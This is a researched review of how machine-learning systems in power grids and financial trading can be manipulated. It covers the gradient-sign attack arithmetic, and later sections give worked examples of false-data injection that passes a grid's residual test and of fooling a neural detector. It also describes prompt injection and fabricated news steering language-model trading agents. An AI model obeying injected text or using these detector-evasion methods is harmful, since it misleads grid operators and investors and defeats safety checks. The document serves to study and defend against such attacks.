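# Adversarial manipulation of AI systems in power grids and financial trading: which attacks are realistic and what evidence exists

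## How AI systems in grids and markets can be manipulated

Power companies and trading firms use machine learning, software that derives its rules from past data, to forecast demand and prices, detect faults and decide what to buy or sell. Someone who can influence the data going into such software may be able to make it err. Data altered for this purpose is called an adversarial input, and the study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 preprints on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024. Much of this research concerns images. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that 63% used images in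 their tests. Data in a grid or a market is tied to physical equipment or other people's money, and that changes which attacks can work.

### How a grid operator keeps supply and demand equal

Generators have to produce electricity at almost the moment customers use it. In the United States, more than 60 balancing authorities keep supply and demand equal, each in its own area, according to the Department of Energy's *How it Works*.

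The operator first forecasts the next day's demand from weather, past consumption, habits and economic activity. Forecasters at NESO, Britain's national system operator, sometimes work from the demand curves of earlier years, according to its page *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*. The operator then uses the forecast to schedule power plants. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, accepts generators' offers, cheapest first, until they cover the forecast demand. It then checks whether the chosen plants meet its reliability requirements and may add more.

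On the day itself, the operator measures how well supply matches demand. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that sets North American reliability standards, likens a whole interconnected grid to one large machine whose speed is the frequency, normally 60 cycles a second. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short. Most balancing authorities also watch their area control error, a figure in megawatts that combines how far flows to neighbours are from schedule with how far frequency is from its nominal value. Operators at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) get new figures on generation and demand every two seconds.

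Automatic controls then correct the imbalance by raising or lowering the output of plants. Operators also keep reserve generating capacity ready to cover forecast errors and failures. Some of it can respond within ten minutes, some within thirty. If frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which removes more supply. That began to happen in Texas in February 2021, and the grid operator had utilities cut off customers in rotation over three days to stop the decline in frequency.

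A learned model can be used at any of these steps. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on models that forecast demand, wind and solar output, classify faults, judge whether the grid would survive a disturbance, and act in an emergency. Other models carry out state estimation, the calculation that turns meter readings into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. The inputs come from ordinary meters, fast synchronised sensors, and outside services such as weather feeds. How much harm an error does depends on where the model is used. Operators have hours to take new measurements and correct a bad day-ahead forecast, and reserve exists for that kind of mistake, but a bad emergency-control decision leaves them far less time.

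### How an exchange matches orders

An exchange keeps an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting for a counterparty. Suppose the best waiting sell orders are 300 shares at $100.02 and 500 shares at $100.04. A trader who sends an order to buy 400 shares at up to $100.05 gets 300 at the first price and 100 at the second. If the limit were $100.00, the order would join the book and wait. Many exchanges rank waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival. Many of the orders in the book come from market makers, who quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the difference.

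Exchanges match orders by fixed rules, but learned models are used for other tasks. A trading firm may use one to predict the next price move from the state of the order book, a market maker may use one to set its quotes, and an exchange may use one to look for abuse. A trading agent is a language model that reads market data and news and issues trading decisions, so its inputs also include text.

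To tamper with meter readings in a power grid, an attacker has to break into the networks that carry them. In markets, by contrast, the order book takes orders from every trader by design, and each order becomes data for everyone else's models. Spoofing therefore requires no intrusion, since it means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand.

### Types of attack

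An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, for example by supplying false weather data that lowers tomorrow's demand forecast. A poisoning attack alters the training data, so the trained model is itself faulty. If the owner retrains the model every night on the latest readings, the same false reading can distort the current model's output and then corrupt the retrained model.

Researchers disagree widely about how practical poisoning is. Vassilev reported in slides presented in 2025 that poisoning about 0.001% of the training data is enough to induce failures in generative models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call poisoning unrealistic for most businesses, because careful evaluations often find it ineffective and because the owner can sign the data cryptographically or restore an older copy.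 A model trained on text from the open web is much more exposed than one trained on a utility's own meter archive, which probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The text can be in a document or web page that the model retrieves while doing another task. A fabricated-news attack supplies false information rather than hidden instructions, and the agent treats that information as evidence and acts on it, much as a human trader might.

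Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only observe its inputs and outputs. One of the two main black-box methods is to query the model repeatedly and adjust the input each time. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent versions of this method typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is to train a substitute model, craft an input that fools it, and hope that the same input fools the real target. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation under realistic conditions in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

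Even the black-box setting often assumes more access than an attacker would have, since utilities and trading firms have no reason to let outsiders query their demand forecasts or price models. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because an outsider may not learn whether the system reacted, when, or why. Markets are a partial exception, since a firm's orders appear in the order book and a patient rival can try to work out the rule behind them.

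### The arithmetic of an adversarial input

Write $f$ for a trained forecasting model, $x$ for its inputs, $y^*$ for the true values and $\Delta x$ for the attacker's change. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, state the attacker's problem like this:

$$\max_{\Delta x}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y^*_t - f(x+\Delta x)_t\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

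The attacker tries to make the squared error, summed over $T$ hours, as large as possible without changing the inputs by more than $\varepsilon$. The limit represents the need to avoid detection, since someone would notice a large change. The value of $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured; with $p=\infty$, no single input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In a targeted version, the attacker instead picks a false forecast and minimises the distance between it and the model's forecast.

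Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\Delta x = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

$L$ is the error, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how fast the error changes as each input rises. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

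Two inputs are enough to see it work. Let a forecast of demand in megawatts depend on temperature $x_1$ and wind speed $x_2$, both measured in standard deviations from the seasonal norm:

$$f = 1000 + 30x_1 - 20x_2$$

On a warm day with $x = (1,\ 0.5)$, the forecast is 1,020 MW and true demand is 1,025 MW, so the forecast is 5 MW too low. The gradient of the squared error is $2(f-y^*)$ times the weights, or $2 \times (-5) \times (30, -20) = (-300, 200)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker follows the signs of the gradient, lowering the temperature input to 0.9 and raising the wind input to 0.6. The forecast drops to $1000 + 27 - 12 = 1015$ MW, which doubles the error to 10 MW.

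The shift of 5 MW equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times (30 + 20)$, and is the largest that any change within the limit can cause in a linear model. Random errors of the same size do less damage on average, because they move the forecast by +5, +1, −1 or −5 MW depending on their signs, and these shifts average to zero. The difference grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs of weight 25 each, aligned changes add up to 250 MW, while random ones typically add up to about 25 MW. Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why changes too small to notice can overturn a model's output. A simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after the one-step change.

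A real attacker does not know tomorrow's true demand or price, so Kortmann and Cramer use the model's own forecast instead. They add a little random noise to it, because otherwise the error would be zero and there would be no gradient to follow. They also take ten small steps instead of one, which makes the changes less spiky and less noticeable, and they remove any solar output the method adds at night.

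### Four conditions for a realistic attack

That last correction is a small example of a general problem. A change that works in the formula may be useless outside it. A realistic attack has to meet four conditions:

1. Some organisation has deployed the model, and something of consequence depends on its output.
2. The attacker can reach the model's inputs or its training data.
3. The effect survives the physical or market checks that follow.
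4. The gain beats what the attacker could get by an easier route to the same end.

A deployed model is usually one component among several, so fooling it may not be enough for an attack to succeed. In the Facebook spam defences that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, the content classifier that researchers like to attack is the last of four layers, after checks for automation, for stolen or fake accounts and for odd behaviour. Fooling the classifier doesn't help a spammer whose account an earlier layer has already blocked. Grid operators similarly have human dispatchers and reserve capacity as safeguards, and trading firms can limit order sizes and losses.

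How easily an attacker can reach a model's inputs varies a great deal. An attacker can usually obtain and edit a whole image, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a grid model's inputs come from meters scattered over a wide area and are hard to collect, let alone alter. A weather feed from an outside supplier is easier to reach, though others can compare it with public forecasts.

The same review names four requirements that image attacks do not face in the same form. The change must escape both human inspection and the grid's error-checking, including the residual test, which rejects meter readings that do not fit the physical laws of the network. The attacker must compute the change in time. The change must also obey physics, so altering one reading means altering neighbouring ones too. Finally, it must affect the grid's operation as well as fool the model. Some of the studies the review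 covers found that these constraints made models harder to attack. In a market, the equivalent obstacles are trading costs, the reactions of other traders, and the chance that somebody accepts an order the attacker meant to cancel.

Asking whether the attacker has an easier route rules out more attacks than any other test. Raff and colleagues give the example of altering a medical scan to change a cancer diagnosis, when anyone with that much access could edit the patient's record instead. Likewise, an intruder who can rewrite a substation's measurements may also be able to open its breakers. Known criminal behavior fits this reasoning. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the July 2022 logs of a commercial phishing detector for pages that might be adversarial inputs, stopping when they had 100. The pages used simple tricks, such as blurred logos, cropping and altered company names. *A No-Defense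 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detectors, still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade one.

The argument has limits. Opening a breaker is easily noticed, but an attacker who subtly distorts a price forecast could profit for months. The cost estimates also date from 2022 and 2023, and AI tools have since made sophisticated attacks cheaper to engineer. Still, an attack that needs deep access and offers little more than that access already provides is unlikely.

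### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Most of the evidence on grids and markets comes from simulations, in which researchers build a model, attack it on a computer and calculate the damage. Kortmann and Cramer trained a price forecaster on German market data, attacked it with full knowledge of its internals, and calculated the losses for factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. When the changes were small enough to be hard to spot, the factories kept about 90% of the financial advantage of being flexible. Such a result shows that a weakness exists under stated assumptions and roughly how much it could cost, but not that anyone has the assumed access. The assumptions also tend to be generous to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that most studies of grid models assume the attacker has complete information about the power system and the model's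 inputs. Backtests, which replay a trading strategy on historical prices, are also simulations, because those prices cannot react to the attacker's trades.

A test bed is a laboratory copy of a real installation, with real or emulated equipment. It can show whether an attack still works with actual communication protocols, delays and alarms, which a simulation may leave out. But researchers still choose the configuration and normally give the attacker access.

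Tests on deployed systems leave no doubt that the target resembles systems in use. Vassilev and colleagues list several such tests. In one, researchers evaded Proofpoint's commercial e-mail filter by training a shadow copy and applying what they learned to the original. That proves the product was vulnerable at the time of the test, even with its surrounding defences in place, but not that a criminal would have made the effort. Such tests are scarce. Only 20% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed included experiments on real systems.

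Only an incident shows that someone had both the motive and the means to attack. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. Fraudsters seeking unemployment benefits used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Raff and colleagues use the term "real-world" only for cases like this, which occur outside academia and involve malicious intent, and found that many published examples do not qualify.

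The incident record is incomplete because victims may not report attacks and causes are hard to prove. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched about 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Even for the phishing pages they had inspected by eye, they could not rule out gradient methods, since a crafted input can look the same as a lucky guess. A short list of incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, particularly for attacks designed to look like ordinary forecast error.

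## What grid operators and trading firms use

An attacker can only manipulate a model that somebody uses, and public information about use is much better for finance than for electricity. British regulators have surveyed financial firms about machine learning since 2019, while grid operators mostly publish papers about their own projects. Such a paper is good evidence that one operator has built or tried something, but it doesn't show how many others have, and engineers tend to write up the projects they are pleased with.

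### Machine learning in control rooms

Forecasting is probably the grid application that an outsider can reach most easily, because it needs weather data from outside the utility. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists more accurate forecasts as one benefit of AI. A person can overrule a forecast, but operators rely on it to decide how much generating capacity to have ready. If it is 500 MW too low, they may commit up to 500 MW too little and have to make up the difference from reserve on the day, unless a dispatcher catches the error first.

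ERCOT describes decision-support systems for real-time operation that give operators information and recommendations at critical moments but leave the decision to them. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US power industry, offers a similar aid called aLLarMa, which uses a language model to sort and summarise control-room alarms. Operators can ask it about alarms and network data in plain English, and it returns summaries and charts. An attacker who fooled it could still do harm by pushing an important alarm down the list during a disturbance, but would first have to get false alarms into the utility's own systems. EPRI has put the tool online for anyone to test, which gives outsiders a version to query. Attackers on utilities usually lack such access. The online release doesn't show that any control room relies on the tool.

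Other documents suggest that operators were still experimenting two years ago. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents four lessons from PJM's trials and lists five requirements for deploying and maintaining AI. PJM expected that the potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Models have improved greatly since, so the paper is a poor guide to what PJM runs today. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to mid-2024. The group hoped it would ease largely human problems, such as too much data and a growing mental load on operators.

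The systems that act without human approval are closer to the equipment. A protective relay disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, so if a learned model made that decision, a false input could cut off customers before a person reviewed it. PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a committee of the engineering association IEEE, lists two relevant uses as "emerging". One is a neural network that detects high-impedance faults, such as a fallen line on dry ground that draws too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. The other uses fast synchronised measurements to warn early of long-term voltage instability. A person has time to check such a warning, but might not have time to check a fault detector's output if the detector is wired to a breaker.

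The automatic controls that keep frequency steady also act without human intervention, but conventional ones use a fixed formula to calculate each correction from the area control error. An intruder who falsified their inputs would be attacking automation but not machine learning. There is little public evidence that learned models control power plants or breakers on a large grid by themselves, and in most documented uses a person stands between the model and the equipment.

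Use of AI is growing. Jeremy Renshaw, who directs EPRI's work on AI, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects, along with drones and cloud computing. But EPRI promotes such tools, and an "innovative project" may be anything from a pilot to a system staff use every day.

### What the British surveys count

The Bank of England ran the newest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published it on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 answered the full questionnaire, which asked about agents (systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions).

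Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators divided the agents by how much they may do alone, and a firm could report several kinds:

| Kind of agent | Share of firms | Number of firms, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a human decision | 80% | 84 |
| Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
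| Starts and executes actions with little live human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The widely repeated figure of 2% is thus two of the 105 firms. Even if those firms were a random sample of British finance, the result would be consistent with a true share of about 0.2% to 7%. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only.

Trading is also an uncommon task for agents. At most 9% of firms, or about nine, used agents to execute trades or planned to in the coming year. The same was true of payments and of decisions about customers. Productivity tools and coding assistants were much more common.

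The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also contains a figure of 2%, but as a share of AI uses rather than of firms. In that survey, 118 firms described their uses of all types of AI. Of those uses, 2% made decisions fully autonomously and 55% involved some automated decision-making. A bank with one autonomous agent among fifty systems would count fully toward the 2026 figure but hardly at all toward the 2024 one, so the two figures are not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same.

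The surveys suggest that the kinds of model in use have changed. In 2024 the most common kind was gradient boosting, at 32% of uses. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so its result moves in steps and has no useful gradient. The fast gradient sign method therefore doesn't work on it directly, and an attacker would have to query the model or craft inputs on a substitute. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17% of uses that year. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of systems, according to DIGIT. The categories and samples differ somewhat, but a change of that size probably reflects a real shift toward software that takes in text, which makes prompt injection relevant to many more firms.

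Surveys outside Britain are less useful on trading. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (CCAF, Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) covers 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. It reports that customer support is the most common front-office use (74%), while fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) lead in risk and compliance. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) is more relevant to trading and reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production, but that term covers tools that summarise research as well as tools that help to choose trades.

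### Models behind trades

None of these figures measures how much trading depends on machine learning. A firm might use a model to predict the next price move and pass the prediction to an ordinary execution program. The model may influence thousands of orders a day, but the firm might not call it an agent, so we can infer little about such systems from the 9% ceiling. They are also the systems whose predictions false orders in the order book would be most likely to distort.

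JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). "AI" here probably means language models and agents, since automated trading is routine at firms of this size. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes AI's use in autonomous trading and execution as limited.

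This caution may not last. The FCA's *Mills Review*, begun in late 2025, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and predicts that consumers will soon have their own agents. Firms' own plans suggest slower change, at least in trading, because the 9% already includes what they intend to do over the next year.

A firm that keeps people in charge of its trades can still depend on data and models it does not control. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms in the 2026 survey rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of respondents said they understood these outside systems deeply, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security. When several firms buy the same data feed, one false item in it reaches all of them. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three most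 common data suppliers made up 33% of all those named, up from 25% in 2022.

What happens next depends on whether their models react alike. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, and that its tests will focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. Agents that herd after a genuine shock would probably herd after a fabricated one too. But a herding test doesn't require anyone to try to deceive the agents, so it cannot show how hard they would be to deceive.

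### Retail accounts open to outside agents

Private investors can now delegate more to AI than most of the surveyed institutions do. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood opened a test version of Agentic Trading in 2026. The service lets customers connect another company's language-model agent to their accounts and have it trade stocks for them. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets one company publish functions for another company's agent to call. The agent chooses a function and fills in details such as the stock and the number of shares, and the broker's system carries out the request. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have since introduced similar services.

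This divides responsibilities that a single bank would normally hold. The customer picks the agent, another company supplies the model, and the broker receives an order. The broker can check that the account has enough money but has no obvious way to know which headline prompted the purchase. Wang and Saxena point out that such agents take in social media posts, so anyone with a public account on a site that an agent reads can supply some of its input. This makes these agents easier to reach than most other targets in grids or markets.

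These products show that the access exists, but not how many people use it. Wang and Saxena write of thousands of agents reading the same feed under nearly identical policies. They may well be right, but the launch of a beta service doesn't establish it. The number of users matters for the market as a whole because one private investor's order is usually too small to move the price of a large stock, so a fabricated story would have to prompt many such orders at once. It matters much less to the individual customer, who can lose money on a single bad trade.

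Supervision hasn't caught up with these services, and US lawmakers have begun to press the Securities and Exchange Commission on how it will oversee them. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the US guidance on managing model risk, which regulators replaced in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Gaps in the evidence

Trading firms keep their models secret because a rival who understood one could copy it or trade against it. Utilities have security reasons to say little about their control software. A function may therefore be in use even if public documents don't mention it.

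The surveys also group together activities that an attacker would treat very differently. In 2024 the Bank of England grouped exchanges with payment companies, credit reference agencies and issuers of electronic money. That category had the lowest use of AI, at 57%, but the figure doesn't show how many exchanges use learned models to look for market abuse. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents, and the listed types of capital-markets firm do not include companies that trade only on their own account, as many market makers do.

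The definition of AI, "the simulation of human intelligence by machines", adds some noise to the answers, because two firms with the same statistical price model could reasonably have answered differently.

Adversarial testing is the practice about which the least is known. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 72% of firms using AI said they monitored how robust and stable their models were, but that could mean checking that accuracy holds up as markets change rather than having someone try to fool the model. DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms in the 2026 survey did ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic system reviews, and a firm could do all three without simulating an attack. Fifty-seven percent of firms rated the current risk of criminals or others exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. But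 that category can include people using AI to break into banks as well as people deceiving a bank's AI.

A firm may not be able to tell afterwards that someone deceived its trading agent. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. If firms' logs are no more complete, an investigator could see the order but not know which false text caused it.

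No survey measures how easily outsiders can influence a model's inputs, so the exposure ratings below are estimates based on where each function gets its data.

| Function | Who or what acts on the output | Exposure to outside data | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of demand, wind and solar output | Scheduling software, with staff able to correct it | Medium: weather feeds | ERCOT white paper |
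| Alarm sorting and advice to grid operators | A human operator | Low: the utility's own data | EPRI tool, ERCOT white paper |
| Detection of hard-to-see line faults | A person, or a breaker if connected to one | Low: local sensors | Emerging, per PES PSRC |
| Price prediction and quoting | Often an automatic trading program | High: any trader can add orders | Firms keep details secret |
| Surveillance for market abuse | Usually compliance staff | High: suspects generate the data | No separate survey figure |
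| Trade execution by institutions' agents | Varies from human approval to the agent itself | High: prices and news | At most 9% of firms, including plans, per DIGIT |
| Retail trading agents | The agent, through the broker's system | Very high: news and social media | Three brokers, per Wang and Saxena |

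## When false meter readings pass a grid's checks

Grid meters drift and fail, so operators don't rely on any single reading. State estimation combines the readings into one picture of the grid and exposes bad ones, because true readings have to agree with each other and with the physics of the network. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows the network can change several readings together so that they still agree. State estimation is a fixed formula, so neither the attacker nor the operator needs machine learning for this attack to work. But many learned models take their inputs from the same meters, and an attacker who wants to fool one of them usually has to get past the operator's check as well.

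### State estimation and the residual test

A bus is a point on the grid where lines, power plants and customers connect. Power flows along a line when the voltage wave at one end runs slightly ahead of the wave at the other, and this lead is the difference in phase angle between the two buses. An operator who knew every angle could calculate every flow, but most meters report flows, so the operator has to work backwards to the angles.

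In the simplified linear model, which engineers call the DC model, the readings and the angles are related like this:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown angles, and $e$ is the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ gives how much each reading changes when each angle changes. It depends only on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties.

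There are more readings than unknowns, so usually no set of angles fits all of them exactly. The operator's software picks the angles $\hat{x}$ that make the weighted sum of squared misfits as small as possible:

$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

$W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the misfit that remains. The residual test raises an alarm if the residual's size, $\lVert r\rVert$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the operator sets based on how many false alarms they will tolerate.

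Suppose an attacker adds false amounts $a$ to the readings. If $a = Hc$ for some list of angle changes $c$, the new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

This is the same residual as before the attack. The operator's estimate of the grid's state has shifted by $c$, which the attacker can make as large as they like, but the alarm is exactly as likely to go off as before. The false readings match a state the grid could be in, so they are consistent with each other.

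### A loop of three buses

Take three buses joined in a loop by identical lines, each with a reactance (its opposition to alternating current) of 1. Bus 1 is the reference, with its angle set to zero, so the unknowns are the angles at buses 2 and 3. The flow on each line is the difference between the angles at its ends, which gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

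for the flows 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Whatever the angles are, flow 1–2 plus flow 2–3 must equal flow 1–3. Let one unit of power be 100 MW, and suppose the true flows are 40, 50 and 10 MW.

| | True readings | Flow 1–2 altered | Flows 1–2 and 2–3 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow 1–2 | 40 MW | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| Flow 2–3 | 10 MW | 10 MW | 20 MW |
| Flow 1–3 | 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Mismatch around the loop | 0 | −10 MW | 0 |
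| Size of residual | 0 | 0.058 | 0 |

Lowering the first reading by 0.1 units breaks the rule by 10 MW. The software spreads this mismatch evenly over the three readings and estimates flows of 33.3, 46.7 and 13.3 MW, each 3.3 MW away from its meter reading. The residual is $0.0333 \times \sqrt{3}$, or about 0.058 units. If the meters typically err by 2 MW and the operator accepts a false alarm 5% of the time, the threshold is about 0.039 units, and this attack sets off the alarm roughly four times in five.

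If the attacker also raises the reading for flow 2–3 by 0.1, the readings satisfy the rule again. The combined change $(-0.1, 0, 0.1)$ equals $Hc$ with $c = (0.1, 0)$, a false shift in the angle at bus 2. The operator now sees 30 MW on a line that carries 40 MW, and no threshold would detect the change.

An attacker who controls only one meter can still make a small false change that will probably go undetected. In the longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) also analyse attacks that exploit the errors the test normally tolerates. In the loop, changing only the flow 1–2 reading by 3 MW would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 14%.

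### How many meters an attacker needs

The loop has only three meters. If the operator also measured the net power entering or leaving each bus, the same false shift at bus 2 would change all three of those additional readings. Bus 2 would appear to consume 10 MW instead of 30, bus 3 would appear to consume 70 MW instead of 60, and the plant at bus 1 would appear to produce 80 MW instead of 90. The attacker would then have to falsify five of the six meters.

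The plant's staff could contradict its false reading over the phone. *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant that avoids this. It is called a load redistribution attack, and it leaves generator readings alone and keeps total demand unchanged. In the loop, the attacker could make 15 MW of demand appear to move from bus 2 to bus 3 by reporting flows of 35, 55 and 20 MW and consumption of 15 MW at bus 2 and 75 MW at bus 3. The plant's reading of 90 MW would still be correct.

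Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any $m-n+1$ meters can always construct an undetectable attack. The attacker has $n$ angles to choose, and each untouched meter imposes one equation on them, so $n-1$ or fewer untouched meters cannot determine all the angles. In the loop with three flow meters, controlling any two is enough. On a standard 300-bus test network, the guarantee requires 824 of 1,122 meters, which no attacker is likely to control.

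That figure is for the worst possible choice of meters, however, and an attacker who can choose needs far fewer. In simulations on five test networks with 9 to 300 buses, Liu and colleagues found an undetectable attack on only four meters in each. An attack on a bus at the end of a single line would be expected to involve four meters, with a flow meter at each end of the line and a power meter at each of the two buses. Such an attack probably does limited damage, since it only shifts some apparent demand between neighbouring buses.

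An attacker who wants to corrupt particular angles needs more meters. Putting a chosen error into one angle in the 300-bus network, regardless of the effect on the others, took at most 27 meters. Targeting ten angles took 55 to 140. Attackers who got their meters at random did much worse. With 30% of the meters, they could construct some undetectable attack about 60% of the time on the 300-bus network but only 10% of the time on the 118-bus one. The attacks needed very little computation, and even a 2009 desktop took only about a tenth of a second to construct the four-meter attack on the largest network.

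Tampering with dozens of separate meters at once is difficult, but an intruder could instead alter the readings on their way to the control centre or on the computers that store them. The number of meters would then matter much less, though an intruder with that access might also have easier ways to do damage.

### Why image-style changes trip the alarm

Since the residual test cannot detect an attack of the form $Hc$, researchers have trained neural networks to recognise such attacks from other patterns in the readings. The attacker must then pass both checks, and could try to fool the neural network by adding a second, small change $\delta$ to the readings, as in attacks on image classifiers.

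Attacks designed for images tend to fail on meter readings because the readings, unlike pixels, have to be consistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a two-million-pixel picture of a red traffic light that a classifier mistakes for a green one after a single pixel is changed. On a grid, the residual test is best at catching a change to a single reading.

The fast gradient sign method, which moves every input up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$, does no better. In the loop, the mismatch would be the sum of three terms, each $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so it could be $\pm\varepsilon$ or $\pm 3\varepsilon$ but never zero.

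Larger networks also leave very little room for such changes. The 118-bus test network has 490 meters and 117 unknown angles. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the network's layout, about 76% of their total squared size ends up in the residual. With a 5% false-alarm rate and equally accurate meters, the alarm would go off at least half the time once $\varepsilon$ exceeded about a third of a meter's typical error. If changes this small could fool a neural network, ordinary noise would presumably also cause it to make mistakes.

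*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on an image classifier with attacks on a detector of false grid data. Stronger changes to the image quickly raised the attack success rate while the picture stayed almost the same. With the grid detector, the success rate stayed low as the residual grew, and the residual crossed the threshold before the attack became effective.

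The attacker can avoid the alarm by giving the second change the same form as the first, $\delta = Hd$. The total change is then $H(c+d)$, which leaves the residual unchanged for any $d$, and the attacker searches over $d$ until the neural network classifies the data as normal. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, 2025) set up the attack this way and look for the smallest such $\delta$. They also restrict $d$ to the angles that $c$ already alters, so the attacker needs no additional meters.

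But the operator's estimate is then off by $c+d$ instead of $c$, so the change that fools the neural network may also undo the attack. In the loop, $c = (0.1, 0)$ alters one angle, and under this restriction $d$ can only make that error larger or smaller. If the neural network accepts nothing above 0.04, the attacker can hide only 4 MW instead of 10. An attacker who alters several angles has more room to change the pattern of the error without shrinking it. Zografopoulos and colleagues report the same conflict in existing studies, where generally the attacks that fooled the detector more often kept less of their original effect.

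Searching for $d$ also requires some knowledge of the neural network. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing methods assume either white-box access or repeated queries to the deployed detector, but that its own attack needs only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs.

### Knowledge of the network

Everything so far assumes that the attacker knows $H$. In 2009, Liu and colleagues thought an attacker might piece it together from a commercial map of North American plants, substations and lines, from satellite photos, or by tricking staff. They were more cautious in the 2011 version of their paper, noting that daily maintenance and unexpected outages frequently change the network's configuration, and that the current configuration is normally available only inside control centres.

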